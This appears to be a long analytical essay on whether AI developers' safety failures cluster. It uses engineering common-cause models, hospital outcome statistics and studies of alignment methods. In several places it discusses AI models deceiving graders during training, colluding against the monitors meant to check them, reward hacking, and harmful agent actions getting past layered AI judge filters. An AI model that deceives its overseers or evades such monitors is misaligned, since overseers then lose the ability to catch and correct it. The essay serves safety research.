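The same one-unit improvement adds 32 percentage points to a decent developer's chances and almost nothing to a hopeless one's. In MIRI's dialogue about drones, Coral uses this curve to explain why advising Mr Topaz would be futile. She puts the odds against his project at 1,000,000 to 1 and supposes that polite advice could make success five times as likely. The odds against it would then be 200,000 to 1, and his chance of success would still round to 0.0%. A competitor who made Topaz rush might cut his chances by a factor of ten, which would also leave the rounded figure at 0.0%.

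Coral thinks it would make sense to help a project that started with a 15% chance of success. If advice multiplied the project's odds by five, its chance would rise to 47%. If a race made the project rush and cut its chance tenfold, it would be left with 1.5%. Both changes therefore matter most for careful developers with a realistic hope of success.

Coral's arithmetic treats the project as a single problem. An improvement that raised the odds on five problems at once would increase the overall chance of success much more. A developer with a one-in-a-million chance of solving all five of a set of equally hard problems has about a 6% chance on each. Multiplying the odds by five on every problem would raise its overall chance to about one in a thousand. The project would still almost certainly fail, but its chance of success would be about a thousand times higher, compared with about five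 times higher if the project were a single problem.

The advantage of institutional reform over technical advances also depends on how difficult each problem is. Suppose Larkfield's quality is two units above the difficulty of four problems and three units below that of the fifth, perhaps making the agent's behaviour hold in new situations. Its chance of solving all five is 3%. Raising its quality by one unit would increase this to 10%, but a technical advance that made the fifth problem as easy as the others would increase it to 53%.

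Clustering is also harder to observe when problems are very hard or very easy. Take two equally common kinds of developer, one with a quality of −1 and the other with a quality of 1. On problems of difficulty 0, they succeed 27% and 73% of the time, and the correlation between problems is 0.21. On problems of difficulty 4, they succeed 0.7% and 4.7% of the time, and the correlation is only 0.02. It is just as weak on very easy problems. So if AI developers' results don't cluster, that may be because the problems are too hard or too easy to separate good developers from bad ones.

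### How engineers allow for common causes

Engineers have dealt with a similar problem since at least the 1970s, because a shared cause can make a device and its backups fail together. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* describes the beta-factor model, perhaps the most widely used approach, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. The model divides a device's failures into those that happen independently and those with a shared cause, and β (beta) is the fraction with a shared cause.

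Imagine two gas detectors, either of which can shut down a plant. Each develops a hidden fault about once in 50 years, and staff test both once a year. A single detector would be out of action about 1% of the time, since a fault lasts six months on average before somebody finds it. For two detectors, the formula is:

chance that both are out of action ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

Here λ is the rate of hidden faults and τ is the time between tests, so λτ is 0.02. If β is zero, neither detector works 0.013% of the time. If β is 10%, the figure is 0.11%, about eight times higher, and shared causes account for nine-tenths of it. A third detector would hardly help, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables every device at once.

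This assumption limits how much backups can reduce risk, much as Soares proposes a limit on the chance of success. The plant can't reduce its risk below the part that comes from the shared cause by buying more detectors. The two-type model has no such limit. A careless developer's protections each fail 70% of the time, so increasing their number from five to 20 cuts the overall chance that all fail from 8.4% to 0.04%. Which model is better depends on how the institution causes failures. The shared-cause assumption fits a launch deadline that cancels every test, but the two-type model may fit overworked staff who only make each test less reliable.

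Engineers often set β by expert judgment, using checklists that include the quality of the organisation. Rausand and Lundteigen reproduce one that Humphreys proposed in 1987. It rates eight factors from worst to best, and the total score gives a β of 0.30 if all are at their worst and about 0.001 if all are at their best. Procedures carry the most weight. A plant rated best for design, testing and environment but worst for procedures and training would have a β of about 0.09, about 90 times that of a plant rated best on every factor. The 37-question checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, includes two questions on competence, training and safety culture.

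These checklists show that engineers expect institutions to affect shared failures, but they don't measure the effect. All of Humphreys's values come from expert judgment. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores in IEC 61508 seem arbitrary, and that improving on one or a few questions doesn't change β. Other models estimate the shared fraction from actual failures. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, describe one that uses an empirical ratio and is supported by an American database of common-cause failures in the nuclear industry. AI developers have no comparable database.

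The engineering figures also suggest that the gap between careful and careless developers in the two-type model is large. β would have to be about 0.2 to match the model's 8.4% chance that five protections, each failing 40% of the time, all fail. The IEC range for sensors and similar devices is 0.01 to 0.1. But AI companies may differ from one another more than well-regulated plants do, and their protections may have more in common than a pair of gas detectors does.

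Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, the common property that exposes several devices to it. For Larkfield, the root cause might be pressure to launch, and the coupling factor is that the same managers run both detection and containment. Reducing the pressure would improve each protection and make joint failure rarer. Larkfield could instead weaken the coupling by paying an unrelated company to contain the agent, which would make joint failure rarer without anyone becoming more careful. In the two-type model, detection and containment fail together 25% of the time if one developer handles both, but 16% of the time if two unrelated developers handle one each.

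### Putting management into risk analysis

The beta-factor model puts the effects of management into a single number, whereas M. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell traces them through individual errors. Probabilistic risk analysis normally estimates how often a system will fail from the chances that its components and operators fail. *Organizational Aspects of Engineering System Safety* (Paté-Cornell, 1990) adds the features of the organisation that make those failures more or less likely. She and the engineer Robert Bea applied the method to jacket platforms, which are offshore oil platforms that stand on a steel frame.

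The analysts list the errors people could make in designing, building and operating a platform, and estimate how likely each one is. They then estimate how likely reviewers are to notice an error and get it corrected, and how likely the platform is to fail with the remaining errors in place. Finally, they combine these probabilities over all possible sequences.

Bea sets out the calculation in the Ship Structure Committee's *The Role of Human Error in Design, Construction, and Reliability* (1994). The values are illustrative and come largely from expert opinion. The experts assume that 20% of designs start with an error. Some are gross errors, such as using the wrong model out of ignorance. Others are errors of judgment, where people can reasonably disagree about the facts or how much risk to accept. A lead engineer, an engineering manager and the constructor each have a chance to notice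 the error.

For a severe gross error, those chances are 45%, 80% and 70%, and the company corrects 90% of the errors that somebody notices, so review removes 87% of severe gross errors. For a minor error of judgment, the chances of noticing are only 5%, 30% and 1%, and the company corrects 20% of the errors that somebody notices, so review removes about 7% of them. Bea attributes the low correction rate to the difficulty of arguing for a slowdown over a minor, debatable error.

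Internal safety authority and willingness to delay would enter the model through that correction rate. If reviewers noticed every minor judgment error but the company corrected only 20% of them, review would remove 20%. The original, rather poor reviewers would remove 31% if the company corrected 90% of what they noticed. Larkfield's engineer noticed the altered stock record, but the company dropped the finding, so a better detector would not have helped much.

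The platform in the example has about a 2 in 1,000 chance of failing each year. Severe design errors survive review in only about 1% of foundations, but they account for 86% of the foundation's risk. When the Ship Structure Committee calculation includes errors in construction and operation, platforms without any errors account for only 4% of the total risk. Paté-Cornell and Bea (1992), in *Management Errors and System Reliability*, likewise attribute only about 5% of the risk to loads far above those the platform was designed for. They conclude that better design review improves safety more efficiently than strengthening the structure. Paté-Cornell estimates that better review costs about a hundredth as much as getting the same benefit by adding steel.

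But better design review helps some parts of the platform more than others. In Bea's example, it roughly halves the chance that the foundation fails and reduces the jacket's by about a fifth, but reduces the deck's by only about 2%, because mistakes in operation cause most deck failures. Bea gives the overall reduction as 22%, though his figures for the three parts imply about 17%. One institutional improvement can therefore reduce several risks and still leave the largest almost unchanged. At an AI company, an excellent review of training methods might similarly have little effect on how staff monitor the finished system.

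The example also assumes that errors in design, construction and operation are independent of one another and across the parts of the platform. It therefore shows how management can change the risk of each error, but does not model the clustering that a common cause would produce. Bea recognises that an error can affect more than one part, for instance if the designers use a bad theory of waves for the whole platform.

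The omission could make a considerable difference. In the example, severe errors in a foundation's design and in its construction each have about a 1% chance of occurring. If they are independent, both occur in about one platform in 9,200. If a careless tenth of companies made all of these errors, both would occur in about one in 925. The average number of errors would be the same, but the dangerous combination would be ten times as common.

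Analysts can also apply the method backwards, starting from an accident. In July 1988, a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. *Learning from the Piper Alpha accident* identifies the events that led to the disaster, the decisions behind them, and then the organisational causes of those decisions. It traces most of the errors and questionable decisions to the organisation's structure, procedures and culture. Studying one accident can reveal a path from management to several failures, but not how often equally poor management produces no accident.

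### If attention is limited

Strength on one alignment subproblem could also make a developer weaker on another. If a company's capacity for careful work is fixed, the attention it gives to one subproblem is unavailable for the rest. Coral points out that OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers specialise in security, can't do a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does, because OpenBSD's developers couldn't review that much code with the same care.

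Suppose every developer has enough attention for three of the five subproblems and picks those three at random. Each developer has a 90% chance of success on each subproblem it picks and a 15% chance on each of the two it neglects. The average success rate per subproblem is still 60%, but the results are very different from those a shared cause would produce.

| | Independent results | Careful and careless developers | Limited attention |
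|---|---|---|---|
| All five succeed | 7.8% | 29.6% | 1.6% |
| All five fail | 1.0% | 8.4% | 0.07% |
| Correlation between two subproblems | 0 | 0.375 | −0.14 |
| Chance of success after one success | 60% | 75% | 54% |
| Chance of success after one failure | 60% | 37.5% | 68% |

If a developer's attention is limited, success at one subproblem is weak evidence of failure at the others. Larkfield's excellent containment might mean that its best engineers weren't working on training. The developer will rarely fail at everything, which is good if any one protection is enough, but it will hardly ever succeed at everything.

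Both effects could operate at once and hide each other. Suppose half of developers can attend to four subproblems and the other half to only two. The better half solves 3.75 subproblems on average and the worse half 2.25, yet the correlation between subproblems is only −0.02. Researchers who looked only at the correlation could wrongly conclude that developers don't differ in quality. They would also need to compare developers' total results, and preferably record how each developer divided its staff and time.

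Limited attention is most plausible for scarce specialists and computing power. It is less plausible for the authority to stop a launch, since using that authority over a failed test leaves it available for a security gap. However, a head of safety who stops too many launches may lose her colleagues' goodwill. A developer can also avoid the trade-off by attempting less, as OpenBSD does. If Larkfield let its agent buy only bandages and gloves, the same staff might have enough time for all five subproblems.

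### If any one developer can cause the harm

A bad purchasing agent mainly harms Larkfield's own customers, but a sufficiently powerful AI system might harm everybody, whoever built it. Safety would then depend on every developer succeeding. With five developers that each face five subproblems, the chance that no developer fails at any subproblem is 0.2% if each is careful or careless independently of the others. If something about the industry made all five careful or all five careless, the chance would be 3.6%.

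The result reverses if one success is enough, for example because the first developer to succeed can protect everyone from the others' systems. The chance that at least one of the five developers solves all its subproblems is 83% if their types are mixed randomly and 50% if they are all of the same type.

When every developer must succeed, the worst one matters most. If four are careful and one is careless, the chance that all five succeed is 0.03%. Making the careless developer as careful as the other four would raise this to 7%, whereas making one of the careful developers perfect would raise it only to 0.05%.

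## Technical failures that different alignment methods share

The probability models would give the same results for a single developer even if the shared cause had nothing to do with the company. Larkfield's agent might fail in several ways because every method available to Larkfield has the same weakness. A more careful company using the same methods would then fail too.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far seven alignment methods share their weaknesses. They reasoned about each method instead of running experiments, and they call the analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. This matters because AI safety increasingly relies on defence in depth, which OpenAI lists among its core safety principles. They calculate that ten independent protections that each fail 10% of the time will all fail at once only one time in ten billion. If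 the ten are perfectly correlated, this happens 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

Even a fairly weak shared cause removes most of the benefit of combining protections. In the beta-factor model, if ten protections each fail 10% of the time and a tenth of each one's failures have a shared cause, all ten fail together about 1% of the time.

### Seven methods and seven ways to fail

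Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing. They consider seven that could affect very different methods:

- Safety tax. The method costs so much money, time or performance that developers won't use it.
- Capability growth. The method stops working above some level of ability, or when ability jumps suddenly.
- Early deception. The system learns early in training to pretend that it has the intended aims.
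- Collusion. AI systems that are supposed to train or monitor one another cooperate against their developers.
- Emergent misalignment. Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Hard evaluation. Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it, so feedback is unreliable.
- Dangerous generalisation. The system behaves well in situations like those in training and badly elsewhere.

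The last column below follows the summary table in their paper.

| Method | How it works | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training reinforces the ones they prefer | Capability growth, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
| Learning from AI feedback | An AI system does the rating, following written principles | The same five, plus collusion |
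| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor | The same five, plus collusion |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and training rewards the winner | Capability growth, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation; safety tax unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and adjust it | Deception, generalisation |
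| Scientist AI | The system explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals | Safety tax; capability growth and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined result | Safety tax, generalisation |

The three methods with a low safety tax (the two kinds of feedback and weak-to-strong training) share almost all their failure modes. Dung and Mai attribute this to how developers use them. All three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from huge amounts of text, and all three need a supervisor who can tell good work from bad. A company that uses all three therefore has less protection than it seems to. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid many of these failures, but at a high safety tax. Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than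 ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task.

Dung and Mai recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, because the only technical failure mode the two share is dangerous generalisation. However, a developer that uses both bears the expense of both. As far as Dung and Mai knew, nobody had yet built debate into a leading AI system.

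Dung and Mai's table and text are inconsistent in places. In the table, iterated amplification avoids deception and collusion, but in the text, AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. They mark capability growth as unclear for Scientist AI in the table but call it a failure mode in the text. Their discussion also gives representation engineering a moderate safety tax and omits its problem with generalisation, contradicting the table on both points. These inconsistencies remain in the 2026 conference version. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, and the methods with a high safety tax look less impressive. The finding about the methods with a low safety tax doesn't depend on any of these entries.

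A more serious limit is that a list of shared conditions doesn't show how often methods fail together. Some conditions may never arise. Even if one does, two methods could fail on different tasks, and either could then catch the other's mistakes.

### What a careful developer could change

Six of the seven failure modes concern AI systems or the tasks people give them. The seventh, the safety tax, concerns developers, who may or may not accept it.

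Researchers measure the alignment tax in several ways. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts both the difficulty of adding a technique to existing training and the loss of general ability, and predicts that developers will adopt low-tax techniques more readily. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) defines the tax as the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed safety target. Fixing the target matters because a method that improves safety very little could otherwise appear to have a low tax.

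In Dung and Mai's analysis, a developer's institutional quality matters mainly because it affects how willing the developer is to accept this tax. Larkfield could give its graders ten minutes per purchase instead of ninety seconds, and they would catch more mistakes. But the agent could still learn to deceive them, or become so good at purchasing that they couldn't judge its decisions. To avoid those failures, Larkfield might have to sell a system that only answers questions about stock. Hospitals that wanted an agent would probably buy from another company.

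Dung and Mai think private companies are unlikely to switch to a less capable kind of system for the sake of safety, because they would fall behind. Dung and Mai look instead to publicly funded projects and political action. Companies have sometimes accepted delays for safety, but a pause usually sets a company back less than such a switch would. If competition stops every company from switching, careful and careless developers will use the same methods, which sacrifice little capability, and face the same technical failures.

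Developer quality could still matter a great deal. If there were a 30% chance that early deception defeats the cheap methods at every company, a careful developer in the two-type model would solve all five subproblems 41% of the time instead of 59%, and a careless one 0.17% instead of 0.24%. The careful developer would still be 243 times as likely to succeed. If the chance of a shared technical failure were 95%, however, the careful developer would succeed only 3% of the time, and choosing it over a careless one would make little practical difference.

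Dung and Mai's paper is also narrower in scope than the claim about developers. It compares methods of making a system aligned and deliberately leaves out monitoring, safety testing and other controls on systems that may be misaligned. To explain failures on all five subproblems, a technical weakness would have to affect detection and containment too. Early deception could do this, since an agent that fools its graders may also fool its testers. The difficulty of evaluation could as well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when nobody can easily check alignment research, it will contain systematic errors that humans and AI agents both miss, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. But neither weakness would explain why Larkfield left a known route to suppliers open for four months.

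Developers' methods may also become more alike. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) analysed 1,601 methods that AI research agents proposed for fixing alignment failures. For each failure, the agents converged on one training method, following the dominant literature. For power seeking, 95% of their proposals used the same family of techniques. Companies that hand alignment research to similar agents could overlook the same problems, even if their safety cultures differ.

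### Experiments on shared failures

Several experiments are relevant to parts of Dung and Mai's analysis, though none compares all seven methods. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tests three remedies for emergent misalignment: diluting the bad training examples with good ones, training the model on good examples afterwards, and telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting.

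All three remedies reduced or eliminated misalignment on standard test questions, but the models could still misbehave when a question resembled the bad training data. When a fifth of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers asked for the answers in the form of code, the rate was 22.3%.

The three remedies shared one hidden failure, as Dung and Mai would expect. A company could apply any of them, pass the standard tests and still release a misaligned model. A rigorous company could also test its model on questions that resemble the training data, which would give it an advantage without requiring a large safety tax. Dubiński and colleagues also found that the third remedy left less misalignment when the model trained on its own outputs. Their experiments were small and they introduced the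 bad behaviour on purpose, so the rates may not apply to commercial models.

However, alignment methods don't all fail in the same way, and a method can reduce some problems while worsening another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that training models to give consistent answers reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the intended task). The training also made models more sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear).

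The evidence on monitoring is more direct. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested filters that approve or block an AI agent's actions, using 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of these, and 5.2% got past both. If their mistakes were independent, only 1.1% would have. Pairing judges from different companies brought no clear improvement. A simple filter based on fixed rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both it and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected from independent mistakes.

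If both companies use similar AI models as monitors, hiring an unrelated company to contain the agent may therefore help Larkfield less than it would in the two-type model. Adding a rule-based filter might help more. A developer with a security mindset would be more likely to add one, and it need not be expensive. But the filter has to suit the task. The filter tested missed 53% of the actions in a set it wasn't designed for, and nobody in the experiment was adapting attacks to get past it. Yang also doesn't claim that the filter and the judges are independent.

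The cause of the overlap between AI judges is uncertain. They may share blind spots, or some actions may be hard for any judge. Yang estimates that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the overlap, depending on the method. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found that seven safeguards against misuse also did not fail independently. They attributed 71% of the association among most of the safeguards to difficulty, but couldn't identify the cause of the rest.

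Different models also make similar mistakes on tasks well outside safety work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that an earlier study reported for human forecasters. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which five coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 programs to the same specification, and many of the programs still failed together. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capability rises. If that continues, using AI to supervise AI will become less reliable at every company, including careful ones.

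*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors if they come from the same developer or have the same basic architecture. Results could therefore cluster by developer because a company reuses its designs, even if its culture has no effect. To separate the effects of design and culture, researchers would have to compare companies that use similar methods but differ in how carefully they work.

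### Differences between companies

If technical weaknesses alone determined safety, models of similar ability built with similar methods should be about equally safe, regardless of which company made them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading companies' safeguards against misuse, has found evidence both for and against this. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, testers found attacks that worked across a range of harmful requests on every system they examined, whatever company had built it.

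Some recent systems failed against basic, widely known attacks, while others took specialists many hours to break. AISI found that a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. It attributes the differences mostly to how much effort and resources companies put into building and testing defences, and to which systems they chose to protect best. Company choices may therefore explain why some systems are harder to break than others, though technical limits may be the reason all of them can be broken.

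However, effort and resources are distinct from culture. AISI also found that the same system could resist requests about biological weapons much better than other harmful requests. Companies appear to have concentrated on the danger that worried them most, which fits the limited-attention model better than a uniform standard of care.

Benchmark scores are similarly uneven. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models released in 2024 and 2025 on three safety tests. Amazon's Nova-Pro and Mistral's Mistral-Large scored similarly on a difficult science exam, at 47% and 44%. But on a test of whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, where 1 is the safest score, Nova-Pro scored 0.75 and Mistral-Large 0.24. A purely technical explanation of this gap would have to rest on some difference between the two models other than general ability.

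The scores don't fit the claim about developers very well either. Two large models from Meta scored similarly on the science exam (47% and 50%) but got 0.78 and 0.39 on harmful tasks, so models from the same company can differ almost as much as models from different companies. The safer of the two had the third-best score of all 18 models on that test, but the fourth-worst on resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Wang and colleagues consider 18 models too few to tell whether a common factor underlies the scores, and the tests measure only how models behave, not how well companies contain them. The results would make more sense if developers decided separately for each product and each danger how much safety work to do.

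## Statistical studies of hospitals, nuclear plants and other workplaces

Eighteen AI models are too few to show whether some developers are better at safety in general, but other industries have enough organisations to test the idea. The United States has thousands of hospitals, each treating many unrelated illnesses under one management, and official records of how their patients fared. Researchers can therefore count outcomes in hospitals instead of relying largely on expert opinion, as Paté-Cornell did to estimate how management affects oil platforms.

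### Treating one illness well and another badly

American hospitals began reporting the quality of their care nationally in the early 2000s. Ashish Jha and colleagues used 2004 data from 3,558 hospitals to find out whether a hospital that treats one condition well also treats others well. *Care In U.S. Hospitals*, a summary from the Commonwealth Fund, which supported the study, describes ten measures covering heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Each records how often staff gave a recommended treatment, such as aspirin within 24 hours of arrival.

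Among hospitals in the top tenth for heart attack care, 73% were in the top quarter for heart failure care and fewer than 1% were in the bottom quarter. But only 33% were in the top quarter for pneumonia care, compared with the 25% expected by chance, and 41% were in the bottom half.

The same specialists often treat heart attacks and heart failure, so this looks more like evidence of good heart departments than of good hospitals. Academic hospitals were slightly better than others on both heart conditions but slightly worse on pneumonia, for which they gave the recommended care 69% of the time, compared with 71% elsewhere. An AI company could show the same pattern. If one excellent group at Larkfield ran both detection and containment, both might go well even while the training team kept approving work because it looked tidy.

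### Death rates across illnesses and operations

Recommended treatments are only part of good care, and death rates show a different pattern. In *Correlations Among Risk-Standardized Mortality Rates and Among Risk-Standardized Readmission Rates Within Hospitals*, Horwitz, Wang and colleagues (2012) studied the same three conditions among older Americans between 2006 and 2009. They compared rates of death within 30 days of admission at 4,559 hospitals, and rates of readmission within 30 days of discharge at 4,468, after adjusting for patients' age, sex and other illnesses.

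| Pair of conditions | Correlation between death rates | Correlation between readmission rates |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack and heart failure | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Heart attack and pneumonia | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Heart failure and pneumonia | 0.41 | 0.47 |

Pneumonia's closest match is now heart failure, so it no longer stands apart from the two heart conditions. We wouldn't expect this if good heart departments explained the pattern. Part of the reason may be statistical. The median hospital had only 48 heart attack cases over the three years, compared with 142 for heart failure and 178 for pneumonia, so chance had more effect on its heart attack death rate.

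Few hospitals did well on one condition and badly on another. Depending on the pair of conditions, between 5% and 8% were in the best quarter for deaths from one and the worst quarter for the other. If the results were unrelated, 12.5% would have been.

Horwitz and colleagues also looked for a single factor behind all three conditions and found one that accounted for 55% of the variation in death rates and 60% of the variation in readmissions. Three unrelated measures would give 33%, so these results don't mean that more than half of a hospital's quality is general. The 55% follows automatically from an average correlation of 0.33, so it adds little to the table. Three conditions are also too few to distinguish one general factor from several narrower ones that overlap.

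The correlations persisted among similar hospitals. Among non-teaching hospitals, for instance, the correlations for deaths ranged from 0.24 to 0.39. Differences between big teaching hospitals and small local ones therefore can't explain the whole pattern.

*Mortality for publicly reported conditions and overall hospital mortality rates* (2013) covers many more conditions, using 6.7 million admissions to 2,322 American hospitals. Being in the top quarter on the three publicly reported conditions multiplied a hospital's odds of being in the top quarter by 8.4 for nine other medical conditions, but by only 2.7 for ten surgical conditions. A hospital's medical results therefore predict its surgical results, but much less strongly than they predict its other medical results.

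English hospitals with good or bad results for one illness similarly tend to have them for others. *Variations and inter-relationship in outcome from emergency admissions in England* (Holt, Sinha and colleagues, 2014) examined 2.4 million emergency patients with 20 conditions. For each condition, it ranked hospitals by their death rates for the other 19 and compared the best fifth with the worst.

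| Condition | Deaths where the other 19 conditions went best | Deaths where they went worst |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 15.0% | 19.8% |
| Sepsis | 24.3% | 32.4% |
| Broken hip | 7.85% | 11.3% |
| Removal of the appendix | 0.12% | 0.25% |

Ranking hospitals by one set of deaths and using the rank to predict a different set avoids part of the circularity in judging an organisation by its results. But the death rates may be correlated for reasons outside the hospital. Holt and colleagues adjusted for local poverty but not for the quality of local family doctors or social care. If patients in one district reach hospital later and sicker, the local hospital's death rates could all be higher, however well it is run.

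*Are Mortality Rates for Different Operations Related?* (Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer, 2006) used 448,775 American surgical cases to compare hospitals' death rates for each of 11 high-risk operations with their death rates for the others combined. After adjustment for chance variation, the correlations ranged from 0.12 for bypassing a blocked leg artery to 0.35 for removing part of the gullet.

Correlations this small can still matter to patients. After operations on the pancreas, 15.2% of patients died at hospitals whose results on other operations were in the worst fifth, compared with 6.3% at hospitals in the best fifth. But results on other operations did not reliably predict deaths after the removal of a whole lung.

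Dimick and colleagues think different operations share a hospital's intensive care doctors, nurses and routines for preventing infections and blood clots, while patients with different medical conditions often have different staff in different parts of the building. They also cite an earlier heart surgery study, which found that deaths after bypass operations correlated with deaths after two kinds of valve surgery (0.54 and 0.59). Tasks that share more people and routines seem to have more similar results.

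For an AI developer, this favours the weaker prediction that related subproblems go together. Detection and containment may share staff and tools, so success at one should be better evidence of success at the other than of how the agent will behave in an epidemic. Shared resources could also produce the correlation without a shared attitude to safety. A hospital with enough intensive care nurses may do well on every operation even if its managers care no more about safety than managers at other hospitals do.

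### Different results for the same patients

Studies that compare deaths from several illnesses use one measure for fairly similar tasks. The five alignment subproblems differ more from one another. Writing good rules for an agent, for example, has little in common with blocking its access to real suppliers. A harder test is whether hospitals that do well on one kind of result also do well on another.

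Hospitals with low death rates are hardly more likely than others to have low readmission rates. *Relationship Between In-Hospital Adverse Events and Hospital Performance on 30-Day All-cause Mortality* reports a correlation of 0.025 between the two rates for heart failure patients at 3,108 American hospitals. About 8% of the hospitals were in the best quarter on both measures and 7% were in the worst quarter on both, only slightly above the 6% expected by chance.

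The two results may partly work against each other. A hospital that keeps very frail patients alive sends more of them home, where they may fall ill again. Preventing deaths would then raise its readmission rate, and the comparison could hide a real difference in quality. Even so, anyone who judged hospitals by deaths alone would learn almost nothing about readmissions. *Associations between hospital deaths (HSMR), readmission and length of stay (LOS)* (Fekri, Manukyan and Klazinga, 2021) likewise found that performance in one area of care at 119 large Canadian hospitals did not necessarily reflect performance in others.

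Results from Beijing show how record-keeping can confuse the comparison. *Variations in the Quality of Care at Large Public Hospitals in Beijing* covers 39 hospitals and six measures. No hospital did better than expected on all six measures or worse than expected on all six. The largest correlation was negative, at −0.50, and it meant that hospitals where more surgical patients had complications tended to have a smaller share of those patients die.

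One possible explanation is that careful hospitals write down minor complications that others ignore. They would then seem to have more complications but fewer deaths per complication. Similarly, an AI developer that investigates every anomaly could look less safe than one that doesn't, because it would record more incidents.

Consistently bad organisations also seem to be rare. *Using Consistently Low Performance to Identify Low-Quality Physician Groups* examined American doctors' groups on six measures of diabetes care. Fewer than 0.2% of groups were in the bottom quarter on all six in any year. The figure would be about 0.02% if the measures were unrelated, and 25% if the same groups were in the bottom quarter on every measure. Poor performance may cluster slightly, but these results are very far from showing that a group bad at one part of diabetes care is bad at the rest.

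### How much one result reveals

Chance variation makes all these correlations look smaller than they are. *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings Based on Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examines 28 official measures and finds that, on a typical one, repeating the ranking would move about 43% of hospitals into a different quarter of the ranking. The typical measure had a reliability of 0.78, where 1 would mean no noise. A true correlation of 0.5 between two such measures would appear as 0.39. That reduction is noticeable but too small to make a very strong correlation look weak, and the surgical correlations remained modest after Dimick and colleagues adjusted for chance.

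Hospitals therefore fall between the two extremes of the probability models. Their departments aren't independent, but hospitals clearly aren't equally careful about everything, whereas a careful developer is in the two-type model. An intermediate model gives each of Larkfield's five teams a 63% chance of adopting the company's overall standard, and otherwise makes the team careful or careless at random. The correlation in quality between any two teams is then 0.4, towards the upper end of the hospital figures for deaths.

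With the same 90% and 30% success rates as before, the chance of solving all five subproblems is 15.9%. This is about twice the 7.8% for independent results and about half the 29.6% for the original two-type model. One success raises the chance of success on the next subproblem from 60% to 66%, and one failure lowers it to 51%. An outsider who learns of a failure should worry more about Larkfield's other work, but not assume that it is bad too.

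These figures still depend on the large invented gap between careful and careless teams. Differences between hospitals are much smaller. In the study by Horwitz and colleagues, the average death rate was 15.7% for heart attacks and 10.9% for heart failure, and the standard deviation between hospitals was under two percentage points for each. Learning that one heart attack patient died at a hospital therefore raises the expected death rate for its heart failure patients by only about a twentieth of a percentage point. Hospital records are informative because they combine hundreds of cases.

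An AI developer may have only one serious attempt at each subproblem for a given system. A single success or failure is strong evidence about the rest of a developer's work if developers differ as much as the two-type model supposes, but very weak evidence if they differ as little as hospitals do. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that AI developers may well differ more than hospitals do, at least in how well they protect their systems against misuse.

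### Measuring management and safety culture directly

A hospital with a high death rate doesn't necessarily provide bad care. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates* reviews studies that compared death rates with the quality of care. Up to 26 of them found lower death rates where care was better, 16 found no relationship, and nine found higher death rates where care was better. Some researchers have therefore measured management or safety culture directly.

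*How Does Management Matter for Hospital Performance?* scores the management of hospitals in China and compares the scores with several results. Better-managed hospitals tended to have fewer deaths from heart attacks, shorter stays for another group of patients and more satisfied medical staff, and these relationships were stronger in larger hospitals. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if management were a common cause of these results, but money could also explain it, since a richer hospital could afford both better managers and better equipment.

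*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared the results of a safety culture survey of 2,876 people at 63 American nuclear sites with indicators of each site's performance in the same year and the year after. Sites with better survey scores tended to do better on several of the indicators, but not all.

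Comparing survey scores with the following year's performance is more useful than comparing them with the same year's, because people who have just been through an emergency shutdown may rate their plant's culture lower as a result. Putting the survey first doesn't completely solve the problem, since a plant with long-standing equipment problems might have gloomy staff this year and more breakdowns next year even if culture had no effect on either. Some indicators also depend on inspectors' judgment, and inspectors who think a plant has a poor culture may look harder for faults.

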